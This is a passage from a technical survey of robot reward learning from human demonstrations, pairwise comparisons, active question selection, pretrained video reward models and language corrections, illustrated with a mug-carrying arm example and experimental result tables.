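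*Imitating the Imperfect* also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training the policy on a fixed reward. As the policy improves, it reaches states that the demonstrations never covered, where the learned reward may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by asking people about the new behaviour during training, which requires the human effort that T-REX and D-REX were meant to save.

### Starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons

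Segment comparisons would make demonstrations unnecessary if people gave unlimited answers that followed the Bradley-Terry model. But real people give few answers, and each one carries at most one bit. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a demonstration to find roughly the right reward and comparisons to refine it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extends this method, called DemPref.

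DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It begins with all weight vectors **w** of length one or less equally likely. After demonstrations with feature totals Φ(D₁), Φ(D₂) and so on, and answers q₁, q₂ and so on, its belief is

b(**w**) ∝ exp(β_D **w** · Σ Φ(Dᵢ)) × Π P(qⱼ | **w**).

Here Φ stands for the features of a whole trajectory, not a potential. The first factor comes from the demonstrations, and β_D sets how much weight they get. The second factor is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the answers to the comparisons.

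The first factor leaves out Z, the sum over all possible trajectories, which changes with the weights. This saves much computation but can distort the belief. In the mug example with β_D = 1, a demonstration of the detour should raise the probability of *w* = 2 from 0.5 to 0.75. Without Z it stays at 0.5, because the detour's return is −9 for both values of *w*. No demonstration could raise it, because a higher *w* lowers the return of trajectories that spend time near the person and leaves the others unchanged.

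Trusting demonstrations too much is risky even with the full formula. Suppose someone demonstrates the direct route three times but wants the robot to act as if *w* = 2. With β_D = 1, the probability of *w* = 2 falls to 0.06, and it takes three answers in favour of the detour to bring it back above one half. The DemPref experiments mostly set β_D to 0.02, so each demonstration counts for much less.

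### Why demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues argue that a program should collect demonstrations before it asks comparison questions. In their model, the timing of a demonstration doesn't affect its content, because the program doesn't control what the person demonstrates. The program does choose the questions, and it can choose better ones if it already has a rough estimate of the reward. Collecting demonstrations first should therefore provide at least as much total information as collecting them later.

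The argument is sound for a single question but weaker for a series, because the program picks each question for its immediate information gain, which doesn't guarantee the most informative series. The argument also leaves out the possibility that people demonstrate better after watching the robot and thinking about what they want.

A simulation on four tasks supported this order only weakly. For each of 100 random rewards, a simulated user gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. Estimates were consistently better when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small. The demonstration was also the best trajectory available, so the test left out the errors people make when they control a robot.

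### DemPref in simulation and on a robot arm

Having a demonstration mattered much more than when it was given. Palan and colleagues measured how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched that of the true weights. They counted how many questions a program without a demonstration needed to match one that had a single demonstration and ten answers.

| Simulated task | Questions with one demonstration | Questions with none |
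|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving, but worse for the arm. The researchers attributed the arm result to poorer demonstrations, which pulled the starting belief away from the true reward.

Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question. The person ranked all three trajectories, and the best one went into the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, the program then learned as much from 10 questions as it otherwise did from well over 25.

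They tested the method without this addition on a physical Fetch robot with 15 people. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once using Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations, and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because the two methods learned about equally well from a simulated user. They then trained the robot in simulation on each reward and showed people three runs per method in a rearranged scene.

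People significantly preferred both the DemPref robot and DemPref as a training method (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to give demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and IRL learned only from those demonstrations. It often gave too much weight to avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the arm in the test, some of the IRL robots didn't try to reach the goal. Learning from these demonstrations led to too much caution, the opposite of the problem with the drivers.

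People didn't rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), perhaps partly because of the waiting. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or roughly 11 minutes over 15 comparisons. One person also found it hard to tell what the two trajectories were supposed to show.

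## How many comparisons are needed and which pairs to show

People often answer only a small number of comparisons. In the DemPref study, for example, each person answered 15. How much a program can learn from so few answers depends on how many features the reward has, how precisely the robot needs the weights, and which pairs people see.

### The one-bit limit

A *bit* is the information that cuts a set of equally likely possibilities in half. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, so *n* answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ reward functions. Suppose the mug arm's weight on closeness, *w*, lies between 0 and 10, and the program has to place it in an interval 0.1 wide. There are 100 such intervals, so the program needs at least seven answers, because six can distinguish only 64 possibilities. With ten weights of this kind, it needs at least 67 answers. Making every interval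 half as wide raises the minimum by one answer per weight.

These minimums assume that people never make mistakes and that every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each answer provides less information, and the shortfall grows as the program tries to estimate *w* more precisely. If *w* = 1.5, the direct route A and the detour B are tied, so the seated person picks B 50% of the time. If *w* = 1.51, they pick B 50.5% of the time, so one answer provides almost no information about which value is right. Halving the distance between two such candidates also halves the difference in their predictions, so telling them apart takes about four times as many answers.

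### How quickly the error falls

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this for rewards that are a weighted sum of *d* known features. If people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, then fitting the weights to *n* comparisons by maximum likelihood gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

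Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with ten times as many features needs roughly ten times as many. The constant C grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, because when one clip is far better than the other, people nearly always pick it, whatever the exact weights are. The formula doesn't give C a specific value, so an engineer can use it to see how the number of comparisons grows but not to calculate how many to collect.

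The "error" here is how far off the predicted gap between the two returns is, averaged over the pairs that people saw. It can be tiny even if a weight is badly wrong, as with *w* when no clip shows the mug arm near the person.

A good policy therefore also requires that the data cover the best behaviour, meaning that the paired clips must differ in the features that distinguish the best policy from some reference behaviour. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a number that grows as coverage worsens, and the reward lost by the final policy is at most the error multiplied by that number. Their version for whole trajectories also requires knowing how the robot's actions change its state.

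Even this condition isn't enough if the robot just maximises the fitted reward. For any number of comparisons, there is a problem with four possible actions where doing so loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average. The remedy is *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case return over all the weights that the answers leave plausible. If *w* could still be 1 or 2, the worst return is −10 for A and −9 for B, so the pessimistic choice is B, the detour. In a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons, the fitted weights improved steadily with more data, but only the pessimistic policy improved with them. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and no method can beat this in general by more than a constant factor.

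The same paper gives the first bound of this kind for maximum-entropy IRL. It has the same form, with *n* now the number of demonstrations, but the error is also multiplied by the number of trajectories the demonstrator could have produced. The number of demonstrations needed for a given error therefore grows with the square of the number of possible trajectories. For an arm with 3.5 billion possible trajectories, that square is about 10¹⁹, so the bound is useless as a practical estimate. It also doesn't show that demonstrations are inefficient, because Zhu and colleagues expect that a better analysis could reduce the multiplier, and in the DemPref simulations a single demonstration replaced many questions.

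### Choosing the next pair

The bounds apply to pairs already collected. A program that picks its own pairs can look for more informative ones, which is called *active querying*. The simplest rule that follows from the analysis by Zhu and colleagues is to show the pair whose feature difference is least well covered by the earlier pairs.

Most methods for robots also use the person's earlier answers to choose the next pair. The program keeps a posterior distribution over the reward weights, usually as a set of samples. It scores many candidate pairs by how useful an answer would be, given that distribution, and shows the person the highest-scoring pair. After the person answers, it updates the distribution with Bayes' rule and scores the candidates again.

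This procedure is *greedy* because it picks each question without planning later ones. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large problems. The methods differ mainly in how they score a pair.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose the pair expected to remove the most *volume* from the belief, which is a probability distribution over candidate weights. After each answer, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer if the candidate were correct. The volume removed is the amount by which the new total falls short of one before rescaling.

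Let P(A) and P(B) be the program's predicted probabilities of the two answers, averaged over its belief. If the person picks B, the total falls to P(B), so the answer removes 1 − P(B). The expected volume removed is

P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(B)(1 − P(B)) = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)².

A question scores highest when the program considers both answers equally likely. Greedy selection, which picks the highest-scoring question each time, is guaranteed to remove nearly as much volume from the space of possible rewards as the best possible sequence of questions. In simulated driving, the method converged on the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively and methods that didn't construct their own trajectories.

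However, a question can remove a lot of volume without teaching the program anything. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that showing the same clip twice is an optimal question under this score. P(A) and P(B) add up to one, so the score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when both are 0.5. With two identical clips, every candidate reward predicts a 50% chance of each answer, so the score is at its maximum but the answer leaves the belief unchanged.

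The guarantee does not prevent this, because it concerns volume, not information. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the method works in practice because the optimiser usually fails to find the best-scoring question. It returns a local optimum instead, which may well be an informative question.

Milder versions of the problem are more likely to affect people. If a home robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is possible, volume removal favours a pair near the middle, such as 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, because the answer would halve the possibilities if the person could tell the clips apart.

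### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring each pair by its *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. This is equal to

H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable their answer would be even to someone who knew their weights, averaged over the program's belief. A good question is therefore one whose answer the program can't predict but the person finds easy.

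In the mug example, *w* is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A new trajectory C takes 8 seconds, 6 of them within 30 cm of the person, while a new trajectory D takes 17 seconds and never comes that close. If *w* = 1, the returns of C and D are −14 and −17, so the person picks C with probability 0.95. If *w* = 2, the returns are −20 and −17, so the person picks D with probability 0.95.

| Pair | Program's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal score |
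|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| A and A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Volume removal gives all three pairs the same score. Information gain is highest for C and D, where a single answer raises the probability of the value of *w* it supports to 0.95. With A and B, reaching 0.95 takes three answers in a row for the same route. C and D show the trade-off more starkly than A and B do, although neither is a sensible way to carry a mug.

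Calculating information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. Greedily choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain also has a guarantee, if the program picks from a finite list of pairs and its sampling errors are negligible. It needs at most about three times as many questions as the best sequence to get 95% as much information.

The score relies on the Bradley-Terry model to predict which questions people find easy. Under that model, C and D are easy to compare because their returns are three points apart. A person might find the comparison hard, since one is better on speed and the other on distance.

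### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when a program should stop asking questions. Each question gets a penalty in bits, for example for the person's time. The program picks the question with the highest information gain minus penalty, and stops when this difference is negative for every question.

This rule is optimal because information gain has diminishing returns. The expected information gain from a question is never higher after other questions than before them. A series of *k* further questions is therefore worth at most *k* times the value of the best single question now, so if that value is negative, the value of the series is negative too.

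Suppose the program can ask about the mug using only A and B or C and D, and it asks a question only if the answer would yield more than 0.2 bits, a threshold meant to account for the person's time. It asks about C and D, which yields 0.72 bits, 0.52 above the threshold. After the answer, asking about C and D again would yield only 0.16 bits, and asking about A and B would yield 0.03, so it stops. The threshold is hard to set because there is no obvious way to convert a person's time into bits. Bıyık and colleagues tuned it on 100 simulated users and then tested it on 100 others, for whom the rule stopped close to the best moment.

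### Tests of information gain

They compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket. For each task they drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated the answers. The program picked each question from 500,000 pairs made with random actions. The weights were learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. Its questions also led to fewer wrong answers than those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random questions. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal, because a pair of identical clips is then no longer an optimal question, but learning was still faster with information gain.

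Fifteen people then took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 in tests with a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions in a random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, they were significantly more likely to say they couldn't tell the two options apart when volume removal had chosen the question. At the end of the simulated tasks, they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

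The participants never answered random questions, so the study shows that information gain is better than volume removal, but not that either is worth using over random selection. The mini-golf study offers some evidence that choosing questions is worthwhile, because the Gaussian process predicted people's answers better after chosen questions than after random ones.

### Batches and regret

Choosing one question at a time makes people wait while the program scores the candidates. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) therefore presents methods that choose several questions at once, to keep both the number of answers and the waiting time low. The program selects a batch using its current estimate of the reward function, collects all the answers and then updates the estimate. It shouldn't simply select the highest-scoring pairs, because these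 may be nearly identical, in which case the first answer would make the rest largely redundant. Batches also lose some information, because the program can't use the answer to one question to choose others in the same batch.

Another approach is to ask only about uncertainty that affects the robot's behaviour. Maximum-regret selection finds two plausible rewards where acting on one would lose a lot of return if the other were true, and shows the person the best trajectory for each. This lost return is called regret. In the mug example, A is best if *w* = 1 and B is best if *w* = 2, so the program would show A and B, although C and D would reveal more about *w*. This helps when there are many weights, because the program doesn't use questions on weights that don't affect the route.

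### Active querying with neural reward models

A neural network has far too many parameters for the usual methods of sampling from its posterior. Christiano and colleagues instead used their group of separately trained networks and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions disagreed most. They considered this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

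In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues used simulated raters to compare several ways of choosing pairs. Choosing pairs by the networks' disagreement or uncertainty generally worked better than choosing at random, but choosing them to cover as many different states as possible did not.

A more careful comparison, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested five ways of representing a network's uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks. Each reward model started with eight answers, then received 60 more about either random pairs or pairs it chose by information gain from a pool of 150,000. Roughly 5% to 15% of the simulated answers were wrong. The score in the table reflects how well and how early a model predicted answers to new questions.

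| How the method represents uncertainty | Change in score from choosing pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| A normal distribution around one trained network | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| MCMC samples of the network's last layer | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF, a normal distribution over 200 combinations of parameters | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

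Choosing pairs instead of showing random ones clearly helped three of the five methods. It helped the group of five networks most, but with chosen pairs those networks still did about 0.04 worse than PreferenceEKF did with random pairs. In these tests, representing uncertainty better helped more than choosing better questions. The score used to choose pairs also mattered. Choosing them by disagreement or by the uncertainty of the predicted answer did not improve the two best methods over random pairs.

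Better predictions did not clearly improve the robots' performance either. The researchers trained policies on the rewards learned from chosen pairs, and the policies from all five methods performed similarly, as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

Information gain can also fail when there are many features. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) studied assistive robots such as exoskeletons, where a person tries a new control setting and compares it with the previous one. The program can't calculate a setting's features in advance, because they include outcomes that depend on the person's body, such as the energy the person uses, so it learns to predict these outcomes as well as the reward. Their method, Boundary Lookahead, picks the setting whose result should most reduce uncertainty about a group of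 settings that are hard to rank against the previous one.

They tested it on 30 simulated users whose rewards depended nonlinearly on eight outcomes. The table shows how many questions each method needed to predict 90% of preferences correctly.

| How the program chose questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| By information gain | 563 |
| By Boundary Lookahead | 413 |

At an estimated two minutes per question, a person would need nearly 14 hours to answer Boundary Lookahead's questions, about 18 hours less than with random questions. Much of that time would be spent on pairs with nearly equal rewards. When Park and Collins tested the method only on pairs whose rewards were further apart, it needed about 50 questions.

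Information gain saved questions when there were few outcomes, but it needed more questions than random selection with the largest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to select questions about parts of the outcome space with little data, where the candidate rewards disagree only because each extrapolates differently. Boundary Lookahead kept its advantage over random selection. However, when the program could use any control setting, information gain and Boundary Lookahead led to final settings that were about equally good.

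The reward model also limits how much well-chosen questions can reduce the error. With a linear model, the error levelled off above 10% even when Boundary Lookahead was used to choose the questions. Leaving out an outcome the user cared about raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes raised it only a little. Park and Collins therefore advise keeping any feature that plausibly matters, even though each extra feature increases the number of answers needed.

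## Getting by with fewer human labels

Even a program that chooses its questions well may need hundreds of answers. Other methods get more training out of each answer, use a few answers to label clips nobody has judged, train one reward model for many tasks, or collect more informative answers.

### Reusing the robot's experience

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two changes to the method of Christiano and colleagues. The first avoids wasting answers on clips of flailing, by letting the robot explore before anyone answers a question. For the first 10,000 time steps, reinforcement learning maximises a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states,

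bonus(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th closest to s of the states the robot has visited. When people start comparing clips, the robot already has a range of movements to show them.

The other change lets the robot learn from old recordings. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour, so training needed a steady supply of new recordings. Algorithms that reuse old recordings need fewer new ones, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever new answers change the reward model. PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward after each change. Suppose the mug arm recorded both its routes when the estimate of *w* was 1, with returns of −8 for the direct route and −9 for the detour. If later answers raise the estimate to 2, the direct route's return falls to −10 while the detour's stays at −9, and the arm learns from the same recordings to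 take the detour.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers from an automated rater matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the older method, even with up to 2,100 answers, did worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also acted as raters, teaching Hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, where OpenAI had needed about 900, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200.

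Other people may get worse results. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 answers to teach a simulated arm to open a window. PEBBLE did poorly, while a method that started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often. The exploration phase is also risky on a physical robot because the bonus doesn't account for danger. For example, an arm handling a mug could earn the bonus by knocking the mug over.

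PEBBLE is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes several successors, including RUNE, which encourages the robot to explore where its reward models disagree, and RIME, which filters out answers that are probably wrong. *SENIOR* (2025) improves both exploration and the choice of questions, and reports performing 33% better than PEBBLE on average in simulated arm tasks. Its strongest version learned to work a door lock almost perfectly with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

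### Spreading a few answers over unlabelled clips

Recordings of robots are plentiful, and software can cut them into thousands of unlabelled pairs of clips. One method, SURF, trains a reward model on the few labelled pairs, uses the model's predictions to label other pairs, and trains on those too. If the first model is wrong, this reinforces its mistakes. On one simulated Hopper dataset, SURF scored 9, compared with 37 for a model trained on ten labels alone.

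*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents VOTP, which labels the extra pairs by how much they look like the labelled ones. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips get similar numbers. VOTP then matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones by optimal transport. It divides a fixed quantity equally among the labelled clips and moves it to the unlabelled clips, which also receive equal shares. It chooses how much to move between each pair of clips so that the total of amount moved times distance between the clips' numbers is as small as possible. The amount μ that moves between two clips measures how well they match.

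Suppose a person preferred clip B to clip A, and nobody has compared clips X and Y. The score for X over Y is

μ(B, X) μ(A, Y) − μ(B, Y) μ(A, X).

If the plan moves 0.4 from B to X, 0.4 from A to Y, and 0.1 between each of the other two combinations, the score is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, or 60% of the maximum, so VOTP would label X as better. With several labelled pairs, it adds their scores. It discards pairs whose total is close to zero, then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to the rest.

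The researchers tested VOTP with ten labelled pairs per task, plus 10,000 unlabelled pairs for walking tasks and 50,000 for robot-arm tasks. A program, rather than people, supplied most of the labels.

| Source of the reward | Walking, average score | Robot arm, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| Ten labels and SURF | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| Ten labels and VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6% |
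| Labels for every pair | 92.4 | 80.1% |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

On walking, VOTP with ten labels did as well as thousands of labels. On the arm tasks, it closed only part of the gap. Without unlabelled pairs, matching the true reward took 50 to 100 labels on walking and about 1,000 on the arm tasks.

In tests on a physical Sawyer arm, a person gave five preference labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. With VOTP, the arm succeeded in 80% of attempts with the banana and 70% with the drawer, compared with 50% on each task when it learned from the labels alone. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so VOTP added three successes with the banana and two with the drawer.

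Ten answers still provide at most ten bits of information. The rest comes from assuming that similar-looking clips deserve the same answer, which can fail where small differences matter. A robot arm carrying a mug 28 cm from a person looks much like one carrying it 32 cm away, although only the first is closer than the 30 cm limit. The researchers warn that the reward can inherit biases from the video network. A stricter threshold for discarding doubtful pairs improves the labels but leaves fewer of them, and on one walking dataset the strictest setting slightly hurt performance.

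### Reward models trained in advance

VOTP and PEBBLE both need new human labels for every task. A pretrained reward model instead takes a video and an instruction, such as "put the mug on the tray", and scores the robot on a task that may not be in the model's training data.

Early attempts to automate the comparisons used general vision-language models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods, including RL-VLM-F, which trains a task's reward function on pairwise comparisons made by a vision-language model instead of a person. This reduces human labeling, but the comparisons are only as good as the model's interpretation of robot videos.

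Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured that understanding in *RoboReward*. They asked 22 models to rate robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion) and compared the ratings with human-checked labels for 2,831 videos. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, had the smallest average error at 0.67, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69.

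RoboReward was trained on 45,072 examples. Most public robot recordings show successes, so failures were created by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Successful videos were also cut short to create partial successes. Without these invented failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

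The researchers then used the ratings to train a real robot arm, and the results show how much performance is lost by replacing the person. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

### Robometer and its comparisons

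RoboReward learns from scores for single videos. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added comparisons between videos, mainly to use failed attempts. A failed attempt is difficult to score moment by moment, because the robot may come close and then drop the object, but the attempt is clearly worse than a successful one. Their dataset has more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people, and includes many failures.

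Robometer is a vision-language model with three extra outputs, and its training minimises the sum of their losses. The *progress* output estimates how far the task has advanced. Its target at frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames is t/T. The *success* output has a target of 1 on the last frame and 0 before it. The *preference* output takes two videos and predicts which one better fulfils the instruction. Software builds the training pairs for this output without any new human labels.

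| Type of pair | Better video | Worse video |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | A success, or the attempt with the higher score | A failure or lower-scoring attempt at the same task |
| Wrong instruction | A video of the requested task | A video of another task |
| Rewound video | A demonstration played forwards | The same demonstration with some or all of it reversed |

The preference output is computed from both videos together and classifies the pair directly, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward models in earlier sections use the difference between two returns. The robot's reward comes from the progress output, so the comparisons affect it only through the part of the network that all three outputs share.

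The researchers tested versions of Robometer on 976 new trajectories from three institutions. They measured ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They also measured how closely predicted progress tracked elapsed time in successful videos.

| Training | Ranking (τ) | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, without preferences | 0.31 | 0.93 |
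| With preferences, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Adding preferences and failures doubled the ranking score but barely changed the correlation with time, a common test of reward models. A model can therefore do very well on that test and still be poor at telling good attempts from bad ones.

The two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47 on ranking. Robometer scored 0.55 when the researchers trained it on RoboReward's data, so more of its lead over RoboReward came from its own larger dataset than from its training method.

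Robometer also helped real robots learn. In one task, reinforcement learning with its rewards raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% for RoboReward. In a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum reward for moving the wrong object. People only had to reset the scene. Robometer was also better at spotting failures in 100 recorded attempts, scoring 0.81 versus 0.74 on F1, a measure that balances missed failures against false alarms.

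General models have since caught up with specially trained ones. *D&A* (2026) has a vision-language model describe the video and assess it in separate steps, with no special training on robot rewards. With GPT-6 Astra, this method scored 0.714 on Robometer's test set, compared with 0.648 for Robometer. Robometer can also fail to account for earlier events in long tasks, because it receives only a sample of the frames. On the memory measure of a separate benchmark, *RoboValue* (2026), Robometer scored below zero, while RoboReward scored about 80.

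### What is lost when nobody is asked

Robometer's progress target rises from 0 to 1 over any successful demonstration, however carefully the robot moves. The mug arm's direct route and its detour both deliver the mug, so the target reaches 1 for both and doesn't depend on *w*. The comparisons don't help determine *w* either, because the software pairs attempts at the same task only if their outcomes or scores differ. Some of the training data includes scores that people gave for other purposes, but none of it records how this person feels about closeness.

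Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested how much this matters with three other reward models, ReWiND, GVL and Dopamine. They checked how often each model ranked two videos of real robot attempts in the same order as existing human scores. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%.

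In one example, a robot's instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards because the lid ended up near the table. In another, two of the models kept raising the reward while a robot spilled nuts beside a plate. Stating a safety requirement in the instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward will reflect it.

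Pretrained models can still discourage careless behaviour that spoils the task. With Robometer's rewards, a robot learned to avoid collisions that its original policy had caused. A near miss that doesn't affect the outcome is harder to penalise, and the model can't detect contact forces or a weakening grip until they have a visible effect.

In their survey, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 such models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best could rank complete attempts well enough to select or filter them, but their moment-by-moment rewards tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than whether the task's conditions were met. None signalled when the camera had missed the decisive moment, whereas a person comparing clips can answer "can't tell".

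More examples of bad behaviour would help. Tian and colleagues found that GVL's outputs matched human judgements more closely when its prompt included videos of real failures, and that written descriptions of failures helped less. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues suggest adding a safety output to Robometer, but someone would have to provide the safety labels. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which describes another video-based reward model, warns that the model is "not a substitute for robot safety mechanisms". If a pretrained model can already distinguish success from failure, people's time is better spent comparing successful attempts, where the model has the least information about their preferences.

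### Answers worth more than one bit

People can also give more information each time they answer. Torne and colleagues asked about several criteria after one viewing. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025; earlier version 2024), Hirota, Yang and colleagues let people watch one trajectory and say how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove".

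To interpret such remarks, the researchers first train two networks on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. One network turns a trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and the other turns a sentence *l* into a vector ψ(*l*) of the same dimension. Training makes ψ(*l*) point in the same direction as the second trajectory's vector minus the first's. When a person later comments on a trajectory, the program computes φ(τ) + ψ(*l*) to represent an imaginary trajectory with the requested improvement.

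The program then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to two kinds of preference. The improved trajectory should be better than the original, as in an ordinary comparison. It should also be better than the trajectories that other remarks would have produced, because the person presumably mentioned what mattered most. If someone watching the mug arm says "stay farther away" when they could have said "go faster", they reveal something about *w* as well as about distance. A choice among six equally likely remarks carries up to 2.6 bits.

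Ten people tried both comparisons and language feedback with a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon while avoiding a pan, giving 20 answers of each kind. They rated the language method 23.9% higher on average across survey questions, and their ratings of the learned behaviour improved significantly faster with it. Each language answer took 11.3% less time, even with typing, because people watched only one trajectory. But eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient. In a later study with ten people, choosing the trajectories actively led to slightly better ratings than choosing them at random, but the difference in learning was not significant.

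With this method, researchers do some of the work in advance. For the spoon task, they collected 321 trajectories and matched them with 496 sentences using hand-made features such as speed and distance from the pan. The robot may not correctly interpret remarks about objects missing from that data, or vague ones like "Be careful around that stove." Even in simulation, with the kinds of remark it had trained on, the system got the direction of the change wrong in about one in six test examples.

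Instead of answering comparison questions, people can correct the robot when it does something they dislike. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction into many pairwise preferences. The corrected path should be better than the one the robot had planned, so they match the two paths at 30 points and record a preference for the corrected one at each. The timing also provides preferences, because if the person stepped in as the robot's behaviour was getting worse, each moment before the correction should be better than the next.

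Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on 876 corrections that 120 people made to a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Preferences from the corrected path were particularly good for working out where the person wanted the object to go, while those from the timing better predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of about one second. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

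The 30 preferences from one correction are far from independent, so they give less information than 30 separate answers would. The assumption about timing is also crude, since an arm may lift a mug well before it swings too close to someone. Wang and Fitzgerald tried a version that assumes behaviour improves before it gets worse, but it did less well. Corrections also require someone to watch the robot and react before it does harm. The researchers have not yet used the learned values to train a robot, so it is unclear whether those values would reduce the number of corrections people need to make.

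## Training the robot on the learned reward

A fitted reward function only scores behaviour, so engineers still have to find a policy that scores well. An algorithm that searches hard for high scores will also find behaviour that the function scores too highly.

### The 2017 training loop

Christiano and colleagues trained the simulated robot with reinforcement learning, collected human comparisons of its clips, and refitted the reward model, all at the same time. The robot therefore kept practising while the person was still judging earlier clips.

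The reward could therefore change during training. The researchers used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) because methods of this type had worked with changing rewards before. They adjusted only one of its settings, a bonus for varied actions, because TRPO can explore too little when the reward changes.

The reward model averaged three small neural networks and assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. The first batch of questions was about the untrained policy. After that, the rate of questions fell gradually, reaching half its starting level after two million time steps, so people gave more of their answers early but kept answering throughout training.

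In the standard versions of these tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which gives the program a hint about the goal. The researchers therefore made every attempt equally long and changed the true reward to penalize falling, so the program had to learn about falling from the comparisons.

### Results on eight simulated robots

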